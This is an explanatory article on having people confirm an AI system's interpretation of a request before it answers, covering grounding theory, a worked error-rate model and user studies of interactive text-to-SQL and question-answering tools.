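# Human confirmation of a model's interpretation before it answers

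## What does it mean to confirm a model's interpretation before it answers?

Confirming a model's interpretation is a step that comes before an interactive AI system answers. The system presents its reading of a request, or of a photograph, document or recording that came with it, and the person accepts or corrects that reading. Automated telephone services did this long before language models existed, and several AI products of 2026 do something similar before they begin long tasks.

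Suppose four friends eat together, and one of them photographs the bill and types "what's my share?". The photograph cuts off the printed total. The system replies that it has read two pizzas at £13 each, a risotto at £16, a salad at £10 and a bottle of wine at £28. It adds that it takes "my share" to mean an equal quarter, covering only her, and waits for her reply. She answers that the wine cost £23 and that she is also paying for her brother, who is one of the four. The system works out half of the corrected £75 total and replies £37.50.

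The exchange has four steps: the system interprets the input, shows the person its interpretation, lets her accept or correct it, and answers from the accepted or corrected version. The *intermediate interpretation* is what the system takes the request or input to mean, in a form a person can inspect before the final answer exists. If the system had skipped the two middle steps, it would have replied £20, a figure that contains two mistakes, neither of them visible in the reply. A *single-pass output* is a reply of this kind, which a system produces from the input with no human check in between.

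Biancofiore, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Question Answering Systems*, a survey of the field, write single-pass answering as a formula. Given a question *q* and a set *A* of possible answers, the system returns

â = argmax<sub>a∈A</sub> p(a | q),

the answer that is most probable given the question. Confirmation puts another variable in the middle. The system picks its most probable interpretation, ẑ = argmax<sub>z</sub> p(z | q). The person returns z′, which equals ẑ if she accepts it and differs if she corrects it, and the system then answers with argmax<sub>a∈A</sub> p(a | q, z′). The survey's own example of why this might help is "When was Milan founded?", which has one answer for the city and another for the football club. A single-pass system has to settle on one of them, and a bare date does not tell the person which.

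### Neighbouring kinds of check

Other checks resemble this one, and products often mix them. In the bill example they would look like this.

| Kind of check | What the system puts to the person | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Wine £28, and an equal quarter for you alone. Is that right?" | The system waits |
| Implicit confirmation | "Splitting £80 four ways, for you alone…" | The system goes on to the answer |
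| Clarifying question | "Are you paying for anyone else?" | The system waits |
| Approval of an action | "Send £20 to Dana?" | No money moves |
| Review of a finished answer | "Your share is £20." | The answer stands |

Real exchanges can mix features of explicit and implicit confirmation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, reproduce a telephone call in which a client asks a human travel agent for a flight on the 11th. The agent says "On the 11th? OK." and then reads out the flight details. The questioning tone is typical of explicit confirmation, but the agent's check is implicit as defined here, because the agent apparently does not wait for a reply.

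A clarifying question asks for missing information, whereas a confirmation offers one reading for approval. The distinction is less clear when there are only two readings. Biancofiore and colleagues imagine a user who asks who sang the song "Money", where the candidates are Pink Floyd and David Gilmour. Their system replies, "Do you mean the band who sang Money?" This has the form of a confirmation, but it functions as a clarifying question because either "yes" or "no" identifies the artist. With five candidates, a "no" would still leave four. Not all published labels follow this distinction. In one set from 1995, which Jurafsky and Martin reprint, "Okay, do you mean Tuesday the 23rd?" is labelled "clarify", while "confirm" is used for replies such as "Okay, that would be wonderful".

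Approving an action differs from confirming an interpretation because it concerns something the system has already decided to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the two in its developer documentation. Claude stops for a person either to get permission to use a tool, for example to delete a file, or to ask a clarifying question. A person can understand a command and permit it while the system is working on the wrong task.

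The plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a borderline case. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that Claude reads the code and writes a plan, and in most set-ups cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send it back with instructions. But approval also starts the editing, so the user confirms the interpretation and authorises the work in a single step. Users do seem to treat plans differently from permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of the permission requests. It is hard to know how much of that gap comes from users reading plans more closely. Most permission requests are probably for harmless routine commands, as Anthropic notes, and a user who prefers another method may reject a plan even if it interprets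 her request correctly.

Review of a finished answer comes after the system has done its reasoning. A case is harder to classify when the explanation arrives with the first result. In another invented example, a manager asks a database assistant how many customers the firm lost last year, and the screen shows "412" under the line "customers who ordered in 2024 but not in 2025". She can inspect the interpretation, but the answer already exists. If she can correct the line and rerun the query, this is best treated as implicit confirmation, because she is objecting to the interpretation. If she can only accept or reject the 412, she is reviewing an answer.

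### Where the idea comes from

The theory behind the pattern comes from the psychology of conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that speakers and listeners try to establish, for each utterance, a shared belief that the listener has understood it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) described this process, which they call *grounding*, in more detail. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, which they retell with the names Alan and Barbara, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". In Clark and Brennan's account, Alan uttered the whole question in his first turn but did not manage to ask it until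 he had answered Barbara's "have a car?"

The restaurant bill fits the same scheme. The request is a presentation, and the list of dishes belongs to its acceptance phase. The list is also a presentation, which the person must accept in turn. Clark and Brennan saw that this could lead to an infinite regress, with every "yes" needing a further "yes". The regress stops because some evidence of understanding needs no separate acceptance. The usual example is starting on the relevant next turn, because a person who answers a question shows how she understood it.

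Paraphrasing or repeating a request before answering it exposes mistakes that a plausible answer hides. Jurafsky and Martin, following Clark and Schaefer, rank the ways a listener can show understanding from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting the next relevant contribution, a nod or "uh-huh", a paraphrase, and verbatim repetition. A single-pass output is a relevant next contribution, so it gives the second weakest evidence. People ordinarily get by on that evidence because a misunderstanding tends to produce an odd reply. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. But a wrong reply of £20 to someone who asked for her share doesn't seem odd, because an amount of money is the right kind of answer.

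People aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", in Clark and Brennan's phrase, rather than perfect, and the standard rises when details matter. In the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Schaefer studied, customers who received a telephone number repeated it word for word more than 70% of the time. In another exchange, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place and the listener repeats "Forty-one". The man says "Nine" twice, and the listener reads back the correct number. The correction takes only a few words because they caught the mistake before anyone had used the address.

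How much checking is worthwhile depends on what Clark and Brennan call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. People in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just the speaker's, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Mistakes do more or less harm depending on how serious they are, and they tend to spoil what follows. Repairing or preventing them also takes effort. Both the harm and the effort vary with the medium. Speech fades, so a long list is hard to check by ear, while a written one stays on the screen.

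A system that never asks can create extra work for people when it misunderstands them. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the example of a person who tells a robot "It's dark in here". In the evening the person wants the robot to turn on the lamp, and in the early morning to open the curtains. If the robot acts at once on the wrong reading, the person has to notice, undo the action and explain again. In their laboratory study, 32 people who worked with two robots found silent action the least effortful response when the robot had understood them, but not when it had misunderstood.

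### From telephone services to research agents

Automated telephone services needed some version of the read-back because speech recognition so often failed. Many of them used a *frame*, a form with empty slots for the information the system needs, such as dates and locations for a hotel reservation. The textbook appendix *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* describes the system's goal as filling each slot with what the user intends before it acts. The filled frame is a compact intermediate interpretation that the system can read out.

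Designers named the different ways a system can read out its interpretation. In a 2010 restaurant system that Jurafsky and Martin describe, one type of utterance explicitly confirms a value, and another implicitly confirms a value while asking for the next one, as in "You are looking for a restaurant. What type of food do you like?" A caller who wanted a hotel could object at that point, but the system did not require her to respond to the confirmation. Such systems also combined confirmation with clarifying questions. If the recogniser lost one word of a request for flights on the 5th, the system might ask, "going where on the 5th?" The caller could then supply the missing city, and could also hear that the system had recognised the date.

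Confirming everything made calls to speech systems tedious. *Requesting confirmation*, a guide from Nuance, which makes such systems, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and advises designers to collect a group of related items and confirm them together.

A language model can state its interpretation of almost any request in a sentence, so fixed slots are no longer needed. However, models do not readily do this unprompted. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that language models produce far fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other. Some developers have since built a stopping point into their products, mostly for tasks that run for minutes or hours.

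OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a tool that searches many sources and writes a report with citations. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions first. It then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the research begins. The user can also interrupt the research to change its focus. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar process. Gemini writes a plan, and the user can press "Edit plan" before pressing "Start research". The report then usually takes about five to ten minutes.

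A research plan only partly shows how the system interpreted the question. It lists what the system will look up, and the user has to infer the interpretation from that list. Someone who wanted to lease a van might approve a plan to compare vans on price and range without noticing that "price" means the purchase price.

OpenAI also offers deep research to developers who build it into their own software, but that version lacks the check. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, warns that the model will not ask for missing context and starts from the input it receives, so developers who want a clarification step have to add one. The same kind of tool can therefore ask for confirmation in one product and produce a single-pass output in another.

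Claude can ask its questions in a short multiple-choice form, with one to four questions and two to four options for each. According to Anthropic, work then pauses until the application replies, indefinitely if necessary. However, Anthropic has been moving Claude Code away from such pauses. Since 2026, most interactive sessions have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic says this mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt relies on them. Plan mode is still available, but the user has to choose it.

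### Three kinds of mistake

Whether these checks can help depends on where the mistake lies. A system can misread the input, for example by reading £23 as £28. It can read every figure correctly but misunderstand what the person wants, for example by leaving out the brother. Or it can get both right and then reason wrongly, for example by halving £75 and getting £35.50.

Clark and Brennan's theory covers misreadings of the input and of the person's wishes. They distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from also understanding what the speaker meant by it. Misreading the bill is equivalent to not hearing correctly, while leaving out the brother is equivalent to hearing without understanding. The theory doesn't cover the bad division, because grounding ends once the listener has understood. Zheng and colleagues make the same point when they say that grounding establishes enough understanding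 for the purpose at hand, but not that what comes next is right.

A person is best placed to catch a misreading of what she wants, because she is the authority on it. She needs no special skill to see that the system has left out her brother, provided that the interpretation mentions who is paying. If she hasn't made up her mind, though, the system's reading could settle the question for her. Misreadings of the input are generally harder to judge. The woman in the example has the bill in her hand and can compare the wine line with the list. But someone who photographs a menu because she cannot read the language has nothing to compare the system's reading with, so her confirmation would add little.

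Confirming an interpretation can't catch reasoning errors, because they happen afterwards. In one scenario that Zheng and colleagues wrote for their experiment, a person needs a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant asks whether she would rather install it herself or have someone do it. An answer can respect her preference and still recommend an arrangement that misses the deadline. The assistant already knew the deadline and had asked a sensible question, so catching this error would require checking the answer rather than confirming her wishes more carefully.

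That check is not easy either. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues had 21 people each evaluate a correct answer, an answer that broke a stated requirement and an answer that contradicted its own source. Six identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error. The sample is small and the participants were judging finished answers, so the study does not measure how often people notice a wrong interpretation. The results do suggest that people spot a mistake more easily when they can find it by comparing the answer with their own request than when they have to check the sources, and that most people miss both kinds.

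## When can confirmation lower the error rate?

A person who checks an interpretation can make it better or worse. In the restaurant example, the woman fixed two mistakes, but she could also have misremembered the price of the wine and changed a figure that the system had read correctly. Whether confirmation lowers the error rate depends on how often people fix mistakes and how often they introduce them.

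Let *q* be the chance that the system's interpretation is right. Let *a* be the chance of a right answer when the interpretation is right, and *b* the chance when it is wrong. Usually *a* is below 1, because the system can still get the division wrong, and *b* is above 0, because some misreadings do no harm (the wrong name for a dish, say, with the right price). A single-pass system answers correctly with probability

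*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Confirmation changes *q*. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong interpretations that the person notices. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of noticed mistakes that her correction actually fixes. The *false correction rate*, *f*, is the share of right interpretations that she changes into wrong ones. After her reply, the interpretation is right with probability

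*q*′ = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*dr*,

and the accuracy of the answer is *q*′*a* + (1 − *q*′)*b*. Subtracting the single-pass accuracy leaves the gain from confirming:

(*a* − *b*) × [(1 − *q*)*dr* − *qf*].

When *a* is greater than *b*, confirmation helps only if (1 − *q*)*dr* is greater than *qf*, which means the person has to fix more interpretations than she spoils. The two are equal when *q* = *dr*/(*dr* + *f*), so the break-even point depends only on the ratio of *dr* to *f*.

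This example uses invented values: *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.10, *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02. If *q* is 0.80, then 200 of every 1,000 interpretations are wrong. The person notices 120 of them and fixes 96, but spoils 16 of the 800 that were right. The error rate of the answers falls from 22% to 15.2%. If *q* is 0.97, the person fixes about 14 of every 1,000 interpretations and spoils about 19, so the error rate rises from about 7.6% to 8.0%. The break-even point is *q* = 0.96.

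| Chance that the interpretation is right (*q*) | Error rate in one pass | Error rate with confirmation | Highest *f* at which confirming does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 22.0% | 15.2% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 13.5% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.96 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.97 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.5% |

Researchers have counted gains and losses in the same way for language models that revise their answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) both split accuracy after self-correction into right answers kept and wrong answers fixed. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) extends this to any added model call and derives the same break-even condition. In one of its tests, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after receiving worked solutions from another model, Mistral. Llama corrected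 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and lost 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Measured rates for people are scarce, and most come from checks of finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Out of 71 such cases, participants recognised the defect through targeted checks in 30 (a detection rate of about 0.42) and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (a repair rate of 0.87). They fixed two more by other routes. The main difficulty was therefore noticing the defect. Participants also seemed unaware of what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failed cases with a valid rating,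 they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The false correction rate is harder to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the scores. The experts objected to 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the accurate ones. A person can hesitate over a right interpretation and then accept it, so not every such objection is a false correction. But if every objection led to a change, and every change to a wrong score fixed it, these rates would put the break-even point at about 0.81, well below the 0.96 in the invented example.

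### Why a better model needs more careful or more selective checking

As a model improves, a checker has fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to change a correct interpretation to a wrong one. Reitich calculates that, for checking not to raise the error rate, the correction rate must be at least 3 times the corruption rate when 75% of the original answers are right, and 19 times when 95% are. A checker who lowered the error rate with last year's model could therefore raise it with this year's, while checking just as well.

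In practice the checker's behaviour probably changes too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms. If people check interpretations the way the students classified cells, a better model will lower both *d* and *f* by making wrong interpretations rarer. Halving both would leave the break-even point at 0.96, while halving *d* alone would lower it to 0.92. Research on automation also gives some reason to worry that *d* will fall. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people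 detected more failures when the automation was less reliable.

The mistakes that remain may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three language models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. This is weak evidence about people, who have knowledge that the model lacks.

People also have less reason to check carefully when mistakes are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who are paid to review AI output. It proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. It proposes planting wrong outputs in a fixed share of tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. An employer could do this, but a consumer product seems unlikely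 to misinterpret its users' requests on purpose to keep them alert. The theorem also assumes that effort can only improve the output, so it leaves out false corrections.

Alternatively, the system can ask less often. Suppose that *q* is 0.97, so 30 of every 1,000 interpretations are wrong, and that the system can pick out 100 doubtful cases containing 20 of the 30. Within that group, *q* is only 0.80. If the system asks about those cases alone, the person fixes between nine and ten interpretations and spoils between one and two. The overall error rate falls from about 7.6% to 6.9%, whereas asking the same, equally careful person about every case would raise it to 8.0%. The improvement depends on the system's ability to tell which cases are doubtful.

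### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The formula assumes that the system works out its answer from the interpretation it displayed. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers that do this. Their knee X-ray classifier, for example, first predicts features that a person can name, such as bone spurs, and then grades the disease from those features alone. A common alternative predicts the features and the grade side by side from the same image. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a feature in that design has no effect on the grade, so the time spent correcting it is wasted.

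Other designs feed both the features and the original image into the final step, so a correction may have only part of its intended effect. Similarly, a language model that still has the photograph of the bill when it does the sum could use the £28 in the image even after the woman has typed £23.

The formula also assumes the same accuracy, *a*, for a corrected interpretation as for one the system got right unaided. This can overstate the accuracy after correction, because requests that a system misreads may also be harder to answer, and the answering step may handle corrected input poorly. Substituting the true values slightly increased the error in one of Koh and colleagues' models, whose learned features matched the human ones poorly. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found that real corrections,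 made by skin specialists, also lowered a model's accuracy. In the example with *q* = 0.80, the error rate would fall to 17.1% instead of 15.2% if corrected interpretations led to right answers only 75% of the time.

Another assumption is that the display faithfully describes what the system will do. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come close to guaranteeing this in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, which presents a tool that turns questions into database queries. The tool uses fixed rules to translate each part of the query into English; for example, the command SELECT becomes "Return". The description can therefore be wrong only if a rule is wrong.

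A summary that relies on the system's own account has no such guarantee. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested checklists for reviewing the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's log. When the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist did too, and even a careful reader could not detect the error from the checklist alone. If half of all wrong interpretations looked correct when displayed, *d* in the example would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the break-even point from 0.96 to 0.92.

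The person must also know what the right interpretation is. Otherwise she misses mistakes, and she may introduce new ones by changing whatever looks odd. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) gives an idea of how much damage this can do, although it tested language models, not people. It compared correcting speech transcripts with and without the recording. When the model corrected its own drafts without the audio, it damaged between 13% and 32% of those that had no errors, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it damaged between 1% and 3%. These figures are rough because some rest on few error-free drafts and include mere changes of spelling. In the worked example, a false correction rate of 13% to 32% would put the break-even point between 0.60 and 0.79.

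Expertise also matters for detection. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the six beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, while the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Five times, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect but did not recognise what the output meant.

Finally, the system's mistakes must be independent of the person's own misconceptions. A manager might ask for the number of active customers, believing that "active" means having an account, when her firm counts only people who bought something in the past year. If the system makes the same assumption, she will confirm it. If the system uses the firm's definition, she may "correct" it. So a misconception can both lower *d* and raise *f*, and *d* falls furthest when the system tends to make the same mistakes as its users. Experts can have misconceptions too. In *EduPanel*, all 12 experts accepted as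 essentially correct a video explanation that placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI judge flagged the error.

Adding more checkers helps less if they all tend to make the same mistake. Epping and colleagues took majority votes among seven students, which reduced most kinds of error. But when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed slightly more than half of them, and the majority vote missed even more.

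### Why simulated users give an upper bound

Many experiments on confirmation replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program or model that often has access to the right answer. Tian and colleagues' program compares the generated database query with the correct one, part by part, and rewrites the explanation wherever the two differ so that it matches the correct query. It therefore detects every mistake and never changes anything that was right, so *d* is 1 and *f* is 0. The repair rate is slightly below 1 because the tool occasionally makes an error when turning the rewritten explanation back into a query. Koh and colleagues use an "oracle" that supplies the true value of any feature, and describe their bird-identification results as optimistic for that reason.

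When *f* is 0, the condition for confirmation to help becomes (1 − *q*)*dr* > 0, which holds for any system that sometimes misinterprets a request, provided the user can fix at least some of the mistakes. Under the other assumptions, such an experiment therefore cannot show that confirmation does harm. If *d* and *r* are also 1, every interpretation ends up right and the error rate is 1 − *a*, which is 5% in the worked example whatever the value of *q*. At *q* = 0.80, the simulated user cuts the error rate by 17 percentage points and the fallible person cuts it by about 7. At *q* = 0.97, the simulated user lowers it from 7.6% to 5%, while the person raises it to 8.0%.

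Reitich's analysis of an earlier experiment shows the same effect in real data. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly. After it reviewed its own answers, the number fell to 183. When the researchers used the answer key to keep it from changing correct answers, the number rose to 195.

Tests with a simulated perfect user help show whether a system can make use of a good correction. If a tool does badly even then, better checking by real users is unlikely to fix it. But these results are upper bounds, and accuracy with real users can be much lower. Tian and colleagues report 97.9% accuracy with the simulated user and about 86% with 24 people, though on different sets of tasks.

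A language model that plays the user without access to the right answer gives no such bound, because it can be a better or worse partner than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were unusually cooperative and tended to inflate the agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks from the same benchmark, simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones.

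## Does it reduce errors in question answering?

Most experiments that test confirmation in question answering use databases. The system first translates the question into a *formal query*, a short program in a language such as SQL, which the database runs to return a number or a table. The query is an intermediate interpretation because it specifies exactly how the system understood the question. Running it involves no further guesswork, so the answer will be right if the query matches what the person meant and the data are sound.

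*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes a mistake that shows why the query is worth checking. One test question asked, "How many authors are named Adam?" A query that counts names beginning with "Adam" returns 21. Four of the ten people who used an AI system to write their queries submitted one that counted names containing "Adam" anywhere, which returned 39 because it included authors such as Douglas Adams. Anyone who can read the query can see the mistake, but it is hard to notice from the answer alone because 39 looks as plausible as 21.

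Other questions have several reasonable readings. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue can be counted before or after discounts, and with or without returned goods. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's. The year can apply to any of four dates, including the order date and the receipt date. Together these choices give 32 readings. Each produces a well-formed table of nations and sums, and only the person who asked can say which one she wants.

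A system can ask the user to confirm either the SQL query itself or a plainer description of what it means. Few errors can arise after the user confirms the query, but many people cannot read SQL. A description is easier to read, but the system may still mistranslate it into SQL after the user approves it.

### Choosing among candidate queries

In *IQA* (2020), Zafar, Dubey and colleagues built a system that narrows down the possible queries by asking yes-or-no questions. It answers from DBpedia, a large collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things by a relation, for example a program to the operating system it runs on.

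One example question is "List software that is written in C++ and runs on Mac OS." The system first picks out the phrases "software", "written", "C++", "runs" and "Mac OS". It then links each phrase to the DBpedia entry or relation it refers to. It should link "C++" to the programming language C++, not to C, and "written" to the relation "programming language", although the two have no words in common. Finally, the system combines these entries and relations into a query. One wrong link can make the whole query wrong, so questions that mention more things tend to fail more often.

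IQA keeps many candidate queries, whereas a typical single-pass system keeps only the most probable one. It gives each candidate a probability based on how confident the system is in each link and how well the query's structure fits the grammar of the question. It then asks about one piece at a time, such as whether "C++" refers to the programming language C++. The person can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". After a "yes", the system discards every candidate without that reading, and after a "no", it discards every candidate with it. Meanwhile, the screen shows the most probable remaining query in both formal notation and English, and the person can accept it at any point.

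A good question removes a lot of uncertainty and is easy to answer. Zafar and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, *H*, which is highest when all the candidates are equally probable. The *information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before it, minus the uncertainty that the system expects to remain after the reply:

information gain = *H*(now) − [*P*(yes) × *H*(after yes) + *P*(no) × *H*(after no)].

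They combine this with ease of use in a measure called *Option Gain*:

Option Gain = usability<sup>ω</sup> × information gain,

where usability is 1/(1 + complexity). For a question about a phrase, complexity is the difference between the system's label and the person's own wording. For a question about a complete query, it is the number of linked phrases in the query. The exponent ω sets how much usability counts, and at ω = 0 it does not count at all.

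Suppose four equally probable candidates remain, or two bits of uncertainty. In two of them, "written" means the programming language, and in three, "Mac OS" means the operating system. Asking about "written" splits the candidates evenly and gains one bit, while asking about "Mac OS" gains 0.81 bits. But the label "programming language" looks nothing like "written", so it might have a complexity of 1 and a usability of 0.5, while the label "Mac OS" repeats the person's words and has a usability of 1. At ω = 1 the Option Gains are 0.5 for "written" and 0.81 for "Mac OS", so the system asks about "Mac OS" first, whereas at ω = 0 it would ask about "written" first.

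Zafar and colleagues first tested IQA on 2,211 questions from LC-QuAD, a standard collection, with a simulated user that always recognised the right option. For questions that involved two entities or relations, IQA ranked the correct query first in 52% of cases and included it among the candidates in 68%. The gap between these two rates averaged 16.7 percentage points across all levels of complexity. Interaction can recover at most this gap, because a user's answers cannot lead to a query that the system never generated. On more complex questions, WDAqua, a leading single-pass system, started ahead of IQA, but IQA overtook it after a few interactions.

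In a user study, 15 postgraduate computer science students then worked through about 12 questions each. WDAqua had an F1 score of 0.52, which here amounts to the share of questions for which the final query matched the answer key. Students who used IQA scored 0.62 when the system chose its confirmation questions by information gain alone, and 0.72 when it used Option Gain. Confirmation thus came with a gain of up to 20 percentage points, half of which depended on asking questions that people could understand. Students needed about the same number of interactions with both versions, 3.8 and 3.6 on average.

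The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. For the study with students, Zafar and colleagues selected only questions for which IQA could generate the correct query, so the candidates always included it. They did not do the same for WDAqua. The students also worked from someone else's questions, so they had to guess what unclear ones meant.

Zafar and colleagues examined by hand the queries that students confirmed but that differed from the answer key. In 52% of cases the key was too narrow, for example because DBpedia has two relations for a football club's stadium. Another 28.5% were the students' own mistakes, such as confusing Red Willow Creek with a mine called Willow Creek. The remaining 19.5% gave a different type of answer, such as a list instead of a yes or no. The true accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.72, but students did confirm some wrong interpretations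 even when the system asked about one piece at a time.

*PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies the same approach to SQL, with an interface that has GPT-4o write about 50 candidate queries, groups them by the results they produce, and suggests yes-or-no decisions that separate the groups. Twelve people with some knowledge of SQL completed 84.4% of their tasks, counting partial solutions. However, the tasks included describing the candidates as well as finding a query, and the study had no single-pass control. Seven of the 12 failed at least once to find the interpretation they had started with, but settled on other queries that satisfied them when the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives.

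Five participants found queries they considered more useful than the one they had planned. The interface prompted one to consider for the first time whether a film "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or longer. This makes accuracy harder to define, because a person who changes her mind after seeing the options has not corrected an error in the usual sense.

### Editing an explanation of the query

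Yes-or-no questions limit a user to the interpretations the system has generated. STEPS, a tool by Tian and colleagues, lets her write the correction herself. Suppose she wants the names and ages of students over 18, except for anyone called Jordan, and the first query returns only the names of students not called Jordan. STEPS describes the query clause by clause, in the order the database runs them: take the student table, keep the students whose name is not Jordan, return the name. She adds a step that keeps only students over 18 and changes the last step to "return the name and age".

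STEPS then regenerates the clauses for the steps she edited and leaves the rest unchanged. If the edit only swaps one column name for another, STEPS applies a fixed rule. For more complex edits, it uses a neural model that Tian and colleagues trained on 83,000 pairs of descriptions and clauses. If the ages are in another table, STEPS also adds the link to that table.

Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with two earlier tools. In MISP, the person answers yes-or-no questions about whether a particular column belongs in the query. DIY shows which tables, columns and operations the system has matched to the words of the question, and lets the person choose alternatives from drop-down menus. The simulated tests used Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases in many fields, and a model called EditSQL wrote the first query.

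| System | Correct with a perfect simulated user | Tasks completed by people, out of 8 | Tasks correct, out of 8 | Share of completed tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditSQL alone | 57.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MISP | 64.4% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 64.7% | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 97.9% | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

The simulated user knew the right query with all three tools, but MISP and DIY each raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points because they gave the user so few ways to respond. STEPS let the user fix almost anything. When Tian and colleagues replaced EditSQL with a better model that scored 74.5% alone, accuracy with STEPS was 98.1%, almost the same as before. The error model predicts this for a perfect user.

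The 24 people in the user study had ten minutes with each tool. The ten who had never used SQL did about as well as the rest. The percentages in the last column leave out tasks that people skipped or did not reach. When those are counted as wrong, people got about 71% of the eight tasks right with STEPS, 44% with DIY and 21% with MISP. By either measure, STEPS did much better than the other two tools, and SQLucid, a later tool from the same group, also did much better than the tools it was compared with.

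But the study did not include a single-pass condition, so it can't show how much the participants improved on the first query. Some of those first queries were presumably already right. Participants also saw each query's result next to its explanation, so they might have noticed a mistake because the table looked odd. The 86% therefore reflects both confirming an interpretation and reviewing a finished answer.

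### Repairing queries that are already wrong

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), whose five authors also worked on STEPS, reports a less encouraging result. In the study, 26 people tried to correct queries that language-to-SQL models had got wrong. For each query, the software randomly offered either a plain SQL editor or one of three aids: a version of DIY with step-by-step explanations, a diagram of the query, or a dialogue based on MISP.

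| Way of correcting the query | Share corrected | Average time for a successful correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 0.55 | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation with menus (DIY) | 0.56 | 111 seconds |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 0.60 | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 0.53 | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were not statistically significant. On the easiest queries, direct editing was faster than all three aids, taking 32 seconds compared with 96 for the dialogue.

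These figures don't contradict the STEPS study, because the two measured different things. Everyone in Ning and colleagues' study began with a wrong query, so a single-pass system would have scored zero. People who had only the SQL and an editor corrected more than half of the queries. The study therefore suggests that the three aids add little to direct editing, but it doesn't show that checking is useless. It also couldn't measure how often people wrongly change a correct query, because it included none.

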